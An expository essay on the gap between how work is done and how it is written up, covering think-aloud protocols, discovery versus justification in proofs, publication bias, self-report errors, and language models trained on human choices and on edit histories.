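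Ericsson and Simon answered in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that researchers had been asking for the wrong kind of report. They argued that people can report what they are attending to at the moment because that information is in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something a person never attended to, such as the cause of a preference, the person has to infer an answer. On this account, we should expect the errors that Nisbett and Wilson collected.

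Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of report. At the first, a person voices thoughts already in words, such as a sentence under consideration. At the second, the person puts something non-verbal into words, such as a mental picture of how a page should look. At the third, the person selects, infers or explains, perhaps because the experimenter has asked for reasons. Ericsson and Simon expected the first two levels to leave the course of thought unchanged, though putting a picture into words takes time. The third can change what people do because it requires them to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

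People's reports of how they solved a problem can be checked against other evidence. People who merely agree that they used subgoals might be guessing, but if they immediately name specific subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence of how they solved it, it is harder to see how they could have done so without remembering the solution. A researcher studying writers could make a similar check by comparing a transcript with a keystroke log.

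Both sides expect problems when people explain their behaviour afterwards, but they disagree about how widespread those problems are. Nisbett and Wilson drew a general conclusion about higher mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticised them for reviewing earlier research selectively. It also argued that their data could reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that lead participants to answer as they think they should. For instance, participants who deny having changed their minds may want to seem consistent.

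Experimenters can test directly whether thinking aloud changes the task by comparing people who talk with people who work in silence. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (average correlation −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who worked silently. All the procedures tended to slow people down. The results fit Ericsson and Simon's distinction well, although Ericsson co-wrote both works.

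An average across many tasks does not rule out interference in writing, where talking may still be a problem because speaking and composing both use language. Hayes and a colleague found that adults transcribed text more slowly when they had less verbal working memory available, and talking might take up some of it.

Practice also leaves gaps in the transcripts. Ericsson and Simon point out that as people repeat a task, its steps tend to become automatic, leaving fewer intermediate thoughts to report. Flower and Hayes's protocols contained little about how writers form sentences, since adults do this mostly without awareness. A novice struggling with a paragraph may therefore leave a longer record of thought than an experienced writer who sees at once what is wrong with it.

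## Discovery and justification in mathematical and scientific writing

Philosophers named the difference between thinking and presentation decades before psychologists began recording writers at work. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the way a thinker finds a theorem the "context of discovery" and the way he presents it to the public the "context of justification." One of his examples was a mathematician publishing a new proof.

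Reichenbach wanted philosophers to study a rational reconstruction, a version of a scientist's reasoning with the detours removed and the missing steps supplied. A published proof only comes close to this. *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) shows that he did not allow philosophers to improve the argument at will. If the scientist's reasoning contained a fallacy, the reconstruction had to contain it too.

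### A limit proof and its scratch work

Calculus students learn to prove that $x^2$ tends to 4 as $x$ tends to 2. The claim means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $|x^2 - 4| < \varepsilon$ whenever $0 < |x - 2| < \delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that a critic will tolerate in $x^2$, and $\delta$ is how far $x$ may stray from 2. A finished proof might read:

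> Given $\varepsilon > 0$, let $\delta = \min(1, \varepsilon/5)$. Suppose $0 < |x - 2| < \delta$. Then $|x - 2| < 1$, so $1 < x < 3$ and $|x + 2| < 5$. Therefore $|x^2 - 4| = |x - 2||x + 2| < (\varepsilon/5) \cdot 5 = \varepsilon$.

The 5 appears before anything that explains it. The author found it by working backwards from the inequality she needed:

1. She factorises the error: $|x^2 - 4| = |x - 2||x + 2|$.
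2. She can make $|x - 2|$ small by choosing $\delta$, but $|x + 2|$ changes with $x$. Setting $\delta = \varepsilon/|x + 2|$ won't do, because she has to fix $\delta$ before she knows $x$.
3. She therefore looks for a ceiling on $|x + 2|$. If $x$ is within 1 of 2, it lies between 1 and 3, and $|x + 2|$ is below 5.
4. The error is then below $5|x - 2|$, so it is enough to have $|x - 2| < \varepsilon/5$.
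5. She now has two limits on $\delta$, namely 1 and $\varepsilon/5$, and takes the smaller.

Taking the smaller value matters when the critic allows a large error. If $\varepsilon$ is 10, then $\varepsilon/5$ is 2, which would allow $x = 3.9$. Its square is 15.21, which differs from 4 by more than the 10 allowed.

Someone who reads only the proof learns that the claim is true and can check every step. With some patience, they can also work out what the 5 is for. But they do not learn that the 1 was a free choice. Keeping $x$ within ½ of 2 would have given $\delta = \min(1/2, \varepsilon/4.5)$, and the largest $\delta$ that works is $\sqrt{4 + \varepsilon} - 2$. They also do not learn how to begin on a different limit.

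Suppose the next exercise is to prove that $x^3$ tends to 8 as $x$ tends to 2. Copying $\varepsilon/5$ will fail, because with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it allows $x = 2.019$, whose cube is about 8.23. A student who has seen the scratch work factorises again, finds that $x^2 + 2x + 4$ is below 19 when $x$ is between 1 and 3, and writes $\min(1, \varepsilon/19)$.

A reader could also find a workable method by comparing finished proofs and noticing that 5 and 19 are the values of the leftover factor at $x = 3$, though this wouldn't show whether a particular author tried $\varepsilon/|x + 2|$ first. Many textbooks include the scratch work anyway, as do some of the worked solutions that developers use as training data.

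A language model predicting the proof from left to right reaches the 5 before any of the lines that justify it. To predict it correctly, the model must either have memorised the proof or have done the equivalent of steps 1 to 4 before producing the first line.

### What the distinction separates

Later philosophers kept Reichenbach's terms but disagreed about what they mean. On one reading, discovery and justification are successive stages, so a scientist first has an idea and then tests it. The scratch work doesn't fit this reading well, because the author finds and proves the bound $|x + 2| < 5$ in the same line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers most commonly contrast conceiving a theory with assessing it, without assuming that scientists finish one before starting the other.

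Others take the terms to mark two kinds of question. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Context of Discovery Versus Context of Justification and Thomas Kuhn*, separates describing how people came to hold a claim from evaluating whether they were justified, and he believes that nobody has attacked this core of the distinction. Aufrecht replies that this was not Reichenbach's distinction. Reichenbach treated judging an argument as a further task, which philosophers performed on the reconstruction, and he assigned it to neither context. Her objection is historical, and she agrees that Hoyningen-Huene's version can be useful. That version suits training data well, because a single document may contain a full answer to one question and almost none to the other. The limit proof, for example, shows that the claim is true but gives only hints about how anyone found it.

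Karl Popper used a similar distinction to limit what philosophers should study. He thought that how someone comes up with a new idea, whether a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a matter for psychology and irrelevant to the logic of science. This view dominated the philosophy of science until the 1970s. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there is now wide agreement that philosophy and empirical research are compatible.

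This dispute affects how much a process record could teach. Reichenbach wrote that the act of discovery "escapes logical analysis" (quoted by Arabatzis in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*). If good ideas come from an unanalysable leap, a record of it gives a learner nothing to imitate. Philosophers who defend the study of discovery concede that no mechanical procedure produces good hypotheses, but argue that some ways of searching are better than others. The scratch work supports them, at least for small problems, since students can learn a method like "factorise, then bound the other factor".

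Norwood Hanson tried to describe a method of discovery for science. A scientist meets a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, and so has reason to pursue that type. Critics objected that many hypotheses would fit any given surprise, and that the scheme starts only after somebody has thought of a hypothesis. Hanson's main example was Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse, but scholars now widely agree that Hanson, despite having Kepler's writings, inferred a plausible process that was not the one Kepler followed.

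### Papers that misdescribe the work

The limit proof does not describe how its author found it. A scientific paper reads more like a story of what happened, since it presents methods, then results, then discussion. Peter Medawar, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, thought this story was false. He answered yes to the title question of his 1964 BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, but he was not accusing scientists of misstating facts or drawing wrong conclusions.

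Medawar objected that scientists present their results without comment, as if they had no ideas until the data arrived, and consider what the data might mean only in the discussion section. In his view, scientists start with an expectation, which determines what experiments they do and which observations they treat as relevant. They reach this expectation by guesswork, and only the testing is strictly logical. The usual format makes the guess seem to come from the facts.

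Medawar proposed that scientists put the discussion first and admit that they guess. This would show the order of the work more accurately, but an author could adopt the format and still leave out every failed guess. Medawar did not compare any paper with the work behind it. He offered his account as a hypothesis, for which later speakers would provide the evidence.

The historian Frederic Holmes did make such comparisons. He reconstructed Hans Krebs's discovery of how the liver makes urea, using Krebs's laboratory notebooks and interviews with him. In 1931, Krebs and a medical student, Kurt Henseleit, were testing how various substances affected slices of rat liver. They found that ornithine, an amino acid, greatly increased urea production when ammonia was also present. Krebs needed months of further experiments before he could explain this by a cycle in which the liver uses ornithine and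 then regenerates it.

Krebs and Henseleit's 1932 paper sets out the cycle and the evidence for it. The notebooks add the day-by-day order of the experiments, including the months when Krebs had the crucial result without knowing what it meant. They mainly record what he did and measured, so Holmes had to reconstruct his reasons from inference and from interviews given more than forty years later. Recollections that old are open to the doubts Nisbett and Wilson raised about people's explanations of their own behaviour.

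Holmes also studied the papers of the eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier, whose arguments changed from one draft to the next. Lavoisier made some of his discoveries while writing them up. This fits Bereiter and Scardamalia's account of knowledge transforming, in which problems with presentation lead a writer to rethink the subject.

### Late definitions and early guesses

Imre Lakatos complained that mathematics textbooks reverse the order in which definitions arise. His *Proofs and Refutations* is set in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher proves Euler's formula, $V - E + F = 2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The pupils then challenge the proof.

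As *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) explains, a global counterexample refutes the conjecture, while a local one refutes a step in the proof. One of Lakatos's global counterexamples is a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, for which $V - E + F$ is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. A local one arises in the proof after the teacher has flattened the surface and cut it into triangles. He claims that removing the triangles one at a time never changes $V - E + F$, but removing one from the middle takes away a face and no edges or corners. The formula still holds for an ordinary cube, so only the proof needs repair.

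The pupils respond by specifying more carefully which solids the theorem covers and in what order to remove the triangles. A textbook would print the resulting definition at the start, without mentioning the hollow cube that made it necessary. Lakatos's alternative also departs from the actual history, which he puts in the footnotes. It teaches readers a way of improving proofs through an invented classroom discussion that compresses decades of argument.

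George Pólya was more interested in how mathematicians come to believe a result before they can prove it. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), he discusses how Leonhard Euler found the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. An ordinary polynomial can be written as a product of factors, one for each of its roots. Euler treated the sine function as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many roots:

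$$\frac{\sin x}{x} = \left(1 - \frac{x^2}{\pi^2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{x^2}{4\pi^2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{x^2}{9\pi^2}\right)\cdots$$

The usual series for the left-hand side begins $1 - x^2/6$. Multiplying out the right-hand side and comparing the $x^2$ terms gives

$$\frac{1}{\pi^2}\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \cdots\right) = \frac16$$

so the sum is $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.644934. Euler had no justification for applying a rule about finite polynomials to an infinite one. However, he had already estimated the sum numerically, and the two values agreed. This gave him good reason to believe the answer while he still lacked a proof.

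A modern textbook can prove the same result in another way without mentioning the analogy. Pólya complained that students who see only such proofs never learn to guess. He responded by writing more books, so he evidently believed that finished text could teach guessing if its author described the guesses.

### Ways of thinking that papers leave out

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston lists several ways of thinking about a derivative, such as the slope of a tangent, an instantaneous speed, or what a curve looks like under a more and more powerful microscope. He was concerned that the differences between them start to disappear when somebody writes down the formal definition. Saving every draft and keystroke would not prevent this loss, because the mental picture may never have been written down.

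Thurston estimated that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, using gestures, drawings and questions. A lecture to specialists takes an hour, and the written version runs to 15 or 20 pages, which they need hours or even days to understand. When he read papers in his own field, he looked for the thinking behind the text, and once he had the idea he could often have written the formal part himself. People outside the field could not do this. He added that in more algebraic subjects the documents may be closer to how people think.

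His main evidence came from his own career. He first worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published his theorems in the usual compressed style. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to communicate how he really thought in notes he sent to a mailing list of about 1,200 people, and that subject flourished.

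The comparison does not isolate the effect of the writing, because in the later case Thurston was also slow to publish proofs. This left theorems for other people to prove and get credit for, which he thought had helped. His real thoughts were still hard to read when he wrote them down. Admirers told him they had spent three weeks of a seminar working out the details of a single section.

Thurston wrote the essay in reply to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote him often forget he was defending the integrity of his own mathematics. He asked mathematicians to take more care over their proofs, and did not want to lower the standard of proof.

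### The case for the finished form

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn accepted that Thurston had identified weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate. But they thought he had drawn attention away from the need for "truth in advertising" in published research and for a written record that ultimately contains the proofs.

A justification is meant to be checked. Anyone who doubts the limit proof can verify a few inequalities, and it doesn't matter whether its author found the 5 by factorising, by trial and error, or in a friend's notes. On this view, a proof is more useful without its history, because failed attempts would give a checker more to read and more mistakes to separate from the argument.

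Thurston doubted that checking works this way. He thought mathematicians are not very good at verifying formal correctness but are quite good at noticing weak ideas. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. But what happened next supports Jaffe and Quinn, because mathematicians who worked through the details found a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help.

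The defence is weaker for experimental science, because the history of a result is irrelevant only when the document contains everything needed to check it. A valid proof is still valid if nineteen earlier attempts failed. But if nineteen experiments find nothing and the twentieth finds an effect that would occur by chance one time in twenty, the earlier failures are a reason to doubt it, which is why unpublished null results matter.

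### The first Polymath project

Mathematicians seldom leave records that allow a detailed comparison between a proof and the search for it. In February 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers set out to create such a record. He invited anyone interested to use the comments on his blog to search for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem.

The project started with the case of the theorem that concerns strings of 1s, 2s and 3s. A combinatorial line is the set of three strings made by taking a pattern with at least one wildcard and replacing every wildcard with 1, then 2, then 3. The pattern ∗2, for instance, gives 12, 22 and 32. A set can contain six of the nine strings of length two, or 450 of the 729 strings of length six, without including a whole line. The theorem states that for any fixed fraction, however small, a set containing that fraction of all the strings must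 include a line once the strings are long enough. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but could prove it only with advanced methods from ergodic theory. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof, or an explanation of why his approach was unlikely to work.

Barany (2010) studied the project in *But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*. Gowers asked participants not to go away and do calculations on paper, because the point was for everyone to show their thinking. The participants treated this as a guideline rather than a strict rule. The group had a proof within six weeks.

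The participants published the proof under the joint pseudonym Polymath. In *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*, Polymath (2009) describe the paper as a polished account and refer readers to the blog for "a record of the entire thought process". The proof supposes that a set contains no line and shows that the set must then take up a noticeably larger share of some smaller structure of the same kind. Repeating the argument would eventually push the share above 100%, which is impossible. Gowers had first suggested a different strategy, adapted from a theorem about triangles in networks. Readers of the blog comments can follow the group's move from that strategy to the published one.

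Even so, a finished paper can record some of the discovery when its authors choose to include it, and this one does. Earlier work on a related theorem had led the participants to expect that strings of three symbols would be much easier than the general case. Once they had proved the three-symbol case, the rest turned out to be straightforward, and they admit they do not fully understand why. They also mention that ergodic methods partly inspired one step of their supposedly non-ergodic proof.

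The blog does not record the entire thought process. Barany found that participants had edited, amended and removed posts, and whatever they worked out before typing is also missing. Nielsen, in *Bill Thurston on collective progress in mathematics*, found that the single thread of comments sometimes made the discussion hard to follow, and participants wrote frequent summaries to help one another keep up. Reichenbach associated justification with the form in which people communicate their thinking to others, so by his standard every comment on the blog already counts as justification.

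Mathematicians later used both the paper and the blog. *Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem* (2012) is an exposition that its author wrote partly to become familiar with the published argument. *A simple proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem* (2012) follows the same model with significant simplifications. Both were written by specialists, who could supply much of what the paper leaves out. Another mathematician, Tim Austin, was partly inspired by a few of the blog comments and found a new proof using ergodic methods.

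## Selection and self-presentation in written accounts of conduct

If Gowers's group had failed to prove their theorem, their blog comments would still show what they tried, but the group would probably not have written a paper. People choose what to write about before they edit anything, and those choices affect what a large collection of text shows about how people behave.

Suppose a man keeps a blog about running. He enters six races and writes about only the four he finishes, which is selection. In one post he claims to have trained every morning, although he often slept in, which is self-presentation. He also cuts a dull paragraph about his shoes, which is ordinary editing. A keystroke log would recover the paragraph about the shoes. It would not reveal the two missing races, and it would show him typing the claim about his training whether or not it was true. Somebody would need the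 organisers' lists of entrants to find the missing races, and the data from his watch to check the training.

### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Some social scientists have a record of which studies were run, whether or not they were published. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed up 221 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for manuscripts and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They called a result strong if the statistical tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

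| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Most of the selection took place before any editor saw a manuscript. Among the studies that researchers wrote up, journals published 10 of the 17 with null results and 56 of the 87 with strong ones, so the chance of publication hardly depended on the result. Editors may still have favored strong results, because authors may have written up only their most interesting null findings. Authors may also have anticipated rejection. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 believed it had no chance of publication, though some of them found it interesting. Nine had prioritized other projects. The remaining two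 later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

Null results made up 22% of the TESS experiments but only 9% of the published ones. Training a model on the published articles would therefore underrepresent how often hypotheses failed, even if every draft of those articles were included. The study relied on researchers' own descriptions of their results, and TESS experiments are not typical of social science. However, Franco and colleagues argue that the bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere, because researchers who put in the work to win a TESS grant have more reason than most to publish whatever they find.

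Nobody keeps a similar archive of ordinary conduct, so there are no comparable percentages for diets or family quarrels. Selection need not favour success. Newspapers report thefts but not shops where nothing was stolen, so a learner may see too many crimes as well as too many successes.

### How people describe their own behaviour

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the classic account of self-presentation in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). He compared social life to theatre, with people performing for an audience and hiding whatever would spoil the impression. Performers may believe in the performance themselves, so it isn't necessarily a lie. Goffman also observed that people presenting a product tend to show only the finished thing and hide how much or how little work it took. On his account, editing can be a form of self-presentation. For example, if a runner writing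 about a race cuts a paragraph about walking the last mile, the cut makes him look better as well as improving the prose.

Testing a person's account of their own behaviour requires a record that does not depend on their word, such as the usage logs on a phone. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined studies that compared people's reports of their phone and other digital media use with automatic logs. Across 66 comparisons, with about 52,000 participants in total, the average correlation was 0.38. Differences in reported use therefore accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use.

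A correlation measures whether people who report more use also have more use in their logs, but not whether they report the right amount. In one study of 45 people the correlation was 0.87, but participants reported an average of 73 minutes when the logs showed four. Of 49 comparisons of average amounts, only three reported averages were within 5% of the log, while 23 were too high and 23 too low.

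This even split is a reason not to treat the result as evidence of vanity. People may simply find their media use hard to remember, because it is frequent, scattered and mixed with other activities. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who were wrong about why they had acted, these participants were wrong about how much they had done. The logs have faults too, since some may count an application running in the background as use. Questions where one answer is more respectable, such as whether someone voted, would test Goffman's idea better. The studies of media use support only the conclusion that people's statements about their behaviour can be poor evidence of it even when they have little to hide, and a language model that imitated such statements perfectly would reproduce their errors.

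### Whether models expect people to be too rational

A model that has learned from people's accounts of themselves might expect people to be more sensible than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models from 2024. In the first task, the models had to predict what people chose in 9,831 choices between gambles, such as one between a certain $5 and an even chance of $12. At least 15 people had faced each choice. The study counted a choice as rational if it had the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. In this example the rational choice is the gamble, worth $6 on average, although someone who prefers the certain $5 may have good reasons.

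When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule and 0.61 with what people actually chose. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

In the second task, the models had to infer preferences from choices. They compared 47 choices of one set of sweets over others, two at a time, and judged which more strongly showed that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and both were close to a rational model's predictions. In an earlier experiment, people had interpreted one another's choices as if everyone were rational, although they did not choose that way themselves. The models thus seem to have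 learned how people expect one another to behave more accurately than how people do behave.

Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be partly responsible, because it removes mistakes and fallacies from the text that models learn from. They did not test this by changing the training data, and their results suggest that it cannot be the whole explanation. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the expected-value rule, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. If training text had simply taught the models that people maximise expected value, their immediate answers should have shown it too. A model reasoning about gambles may calculate the expected values, as in a textbook, and then predict that people will choose the better gamble.

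Experiments on what models choose for themselves partly support this explanation. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning moved models towards choosing by expected value. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, switched abruptly from the certain sum to the gamble as soon as the gamble was worth more, and showed little of people's usual tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But it strongly preferred bets with known odds to equally valuable bets with unknown odds, which the expected-value rule does not explain. Nor do models become uniformly more rational as they improve. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but often rational answers to questions about beliefs.

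Models can also make human-like choices through a different process from people's. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products such as chef's knives, after a cue that presented the purchase as either a treat or a practical matter. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after the treat cue, a shift in the same direction as people's. The theory they used holds that people shift because a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. Among the ten models for which they could estimate the weight given to price and quality, both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. They compared the models with this theory and with earlier findings about people, so the contrast depends on whether the theory describes people correctly.

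### A model trained on recorded choices

Centaur is a language model trained directly on what people chose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, assembled records of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, and transcribed each experiment into ordinary language. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict the choices. They computed the loss only on the tokens that recorded those choices, so Centaur learned to predict the participants' responses and not the wording of the instructions.

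Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose choices they had left out of training. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur thus typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, up from 56% before fine-tuning. It also improved on Llama in experiments outside its training data. On questions from a law school admission test, for example, the loss fell from 1.92 to 1.65, although the training data contained no studies of logical reasoning.

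These gains are evidence that Llama's original training gave it an incomplete picture of how people choose, at least in laboratories. They do not show how much was missing from the training text. Fine-tuning increased Llama's parameter count by only 0.15%, and some of the improvement may have come from drawing out unused information already in the model.

The main dispute is over what Centaur learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it performed best and replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. If Centaur had followed the order, its predictions would have become much worse, but it still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when its input contained only the participants' earlier choices.

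Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice or to alternate. Such habits are part of conduct, but someone who knew only the habits could not predict what people would do under new rules. Liu and Ding also report that Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions, and they do not reject the general approach. Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object more broadly that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. This is a serious criticism of Centaur as psychology, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what people will do.

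Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) later compared models with people in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. They measured patterns of choice in three tasks, such as how people change their choices after winning or losing. Centaur's patterns differed from people's by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. Those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no comparable training on human choices, differed by between 1.07 and 1.65. Two of the four authors had also worked on Centaur. Other models fine-tuned on people's choices in one task differed from people by 0.40 on that task and 0.62 on a different one, so imitating recorded choices helped most when the recordings came from the same task.

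### Professed norms and conduct

Advice columns, professional codes and obituaries are full of statements about how people should behave, but a lapse is often known to only a few people, who have reasons not to write about it. A model that learns values by imitating text is therefore likely to learn the norms people profess more fully than the norms they follow. Text does include confessions on anonymous forums, court reports and novels about bad behaviour, so the model will learn that people break promises. But it can't reliably estimate how often they do, because writers choose which broken promises to describe.

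One reply is that it is better for a model to learn professed norms than actual behaviour. People skim contracts, but someone who asks an assistant to check a contract does not want it to skim. Liu and colleagues distinguish alignment with human expectations from alignment with human behaviour, and propose a separate model for each. They think a model meant to satisfy expectations should shed habits such as sacrificing quality to save effort.

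This reply assumes that the norms people profess for one another also suit machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) tested the assumption by eliciting people's norms in two economic games. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the division, leaving both with nothing. People held different norms for humans and for language models acting on their behalf. They thought a model dividing the money should not be ungenerous or too generous, but they did not object to a model rejecting an offer to punish unfairness. Most existing text about generosity concerns people, so a model could learn the norms in that text accurately and still misjudge what its user wants.

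People's actions also show things that the norms they profess leave out. Most people would endorse both honesty and kindness, and what they tell a friend about a bad haircut shows which they put first. Their behaviour isn't a perfect guide either, since they may regret the choice.

An assistant with the right norms still has to predict what people will do, because advice that depends on perfect discipline will fail for most people. The unpublished TESS experiments show why it needs both norms and predictions. An assistant helping with research should write up null results, as scientists generally agree they should. But when someone asks whether a treatment works, the assistant also has to expect that many scientists didn't write up their null results, or it will mistake the published successes for the whole record.

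## Edit histories, code commits and revisions as training data

TESS kept a list of its experiments whether or not anyone wrote them up. The software that programmers and Wikipedia editors use keeps a comparable archive automatically, by storing old versions of whatever they change. Much of this archive is public, and developers have used it to train language models on how text and code change.

### What a history keeps

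A diff lists the lines removed and added between two versions of a file. *daVinci-Dev* (Zeng et al., 2026) includes an example from waitress, a web server written in Python. The edit deletes a single line, `value = value.strip()`, which trimmed blank characters from the ends of certain values in each web request. Someone reading only the current file could not tell that the line had been there.

A commit is a saved version of a project with a short message, and a pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project. A pull request has a title and description, often comments from reviewers, and sometimes a link to an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. In the waitress case, the issue gives the reason for the edit, which is that web standards allow some of the characters the program was trimming. Wikipedia's equivalent of a commit is a revision, a saved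 version of an article with an optional note on what the editor changed.

| Record | What it keeps | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | Lines removed and added | Date, order, purpose |
| Commit | The version, its place in the sequence, a short message | Edits the author undid before saving, files read, test results |
| Pull request | Its commits, a description, any linked issue, reviewers' comments | How the author found the right file, attempts never committed |
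| Wikipedia revision | The whole article, the time, sometimes a note | Sources read but not cited, drafts written elsewhere |

Developers also select from the archive. GitHub, which hosts waitress and millions of other projects, keeps both accepted and rejected pull requests. But the two large training projects described below used only merged pull requests, so their training data included few of the proposals that maintainers turned down.

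### From single edits to whole histories

Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Represent Edits*, trained a neural network to summarise an edit as a list of numbers, so that similar edits would have similar lists. They treated each edit separately. Reid and Neubig (2022), in *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, wanted a model of how a document grows from a blank page through many versions. They wrote the probability of a whole history as

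$$p(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_0$ is usually the blank page and $x_i$ is the document after the $i$-th edit. The formula resembles the one for next-token prediction, but each step produces a new version of the document instead of one more token. An ordinary language model gives a probability only to the last version, $x_N$.

Reid and Neubig's model, EditPro, used at most the current version and the two edits before it, because conditioning on every earlier version would have taken too much computation. It first marked which words to keep, delete or replace and where to insert text, and then wrote the new words. They trained it on 2.5 million Wikipedia edits and 2.3 million edits from 700 Python projects.

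In the same year, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained PEER ("plan, edit, explain, repeat") on Wikipedia edits. PEER learns to produce an edit from the old text, some background documents and the editor's note, which serves as the plan. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) did something similar for programming in *OctoPack*. They collected 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages, then selected a small share whose messages read like instructions. A message such as "Add a timeout to the login request" became the instruction, with the old code as the input and the new code as the answer.

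### Google's DIDACT

Google had much more detailed records than GitHub. Its system stores a snapshot whenever one of its programmers saves a file, and it logs each build, the step that turns source code into a working program. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, May 2023) introduced DIDACT, a method for training models on these records instead of only on the finished code.

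Each DIDACT example has a state, which is a code file, an intent and an action. The intent is what prompts the programmer to act, such as a reviewer's comment or an error message from a failed build. The action is the programmer's response, written in a small language called DevScript. If a programmer renames a variable that occurs in forty places, DevScript can express this as one rename, whereas a diff would list forty changed lines. The same format covers repairing builds, writing review comments, answering them, and ordinary editing.

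DIDACT can also take a programmer's recent edits as input. Maniatis and Tarlow show why this matters with a function whose documentation mentions a parameter that the function no longer has. If the programmer has just deleted the parameter on purpose, the model should delete it from the documentation too. If the parameter disappeared by accident, the model should put it back. The current file looks the same in both cases, so the model needs the edit history to tell them apart.

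In another demonstration, Maniatis and Tarlow gave the model a blank file and had it predict one edit after another until it had written a complete program. It began with a working skeleton with the necessary imports, some command-line options and a basic main function. Next it added code to read a file and write results. It then added an option to filter out lines that matched a pattern, which required changes in several parts of the file. The model went back and altered what it had already written, which is close to what Newman thought models could not learn from books. But Maniatis and Tarlow describe only one program, and they give no success rate or comparison with a model trained on finished code.

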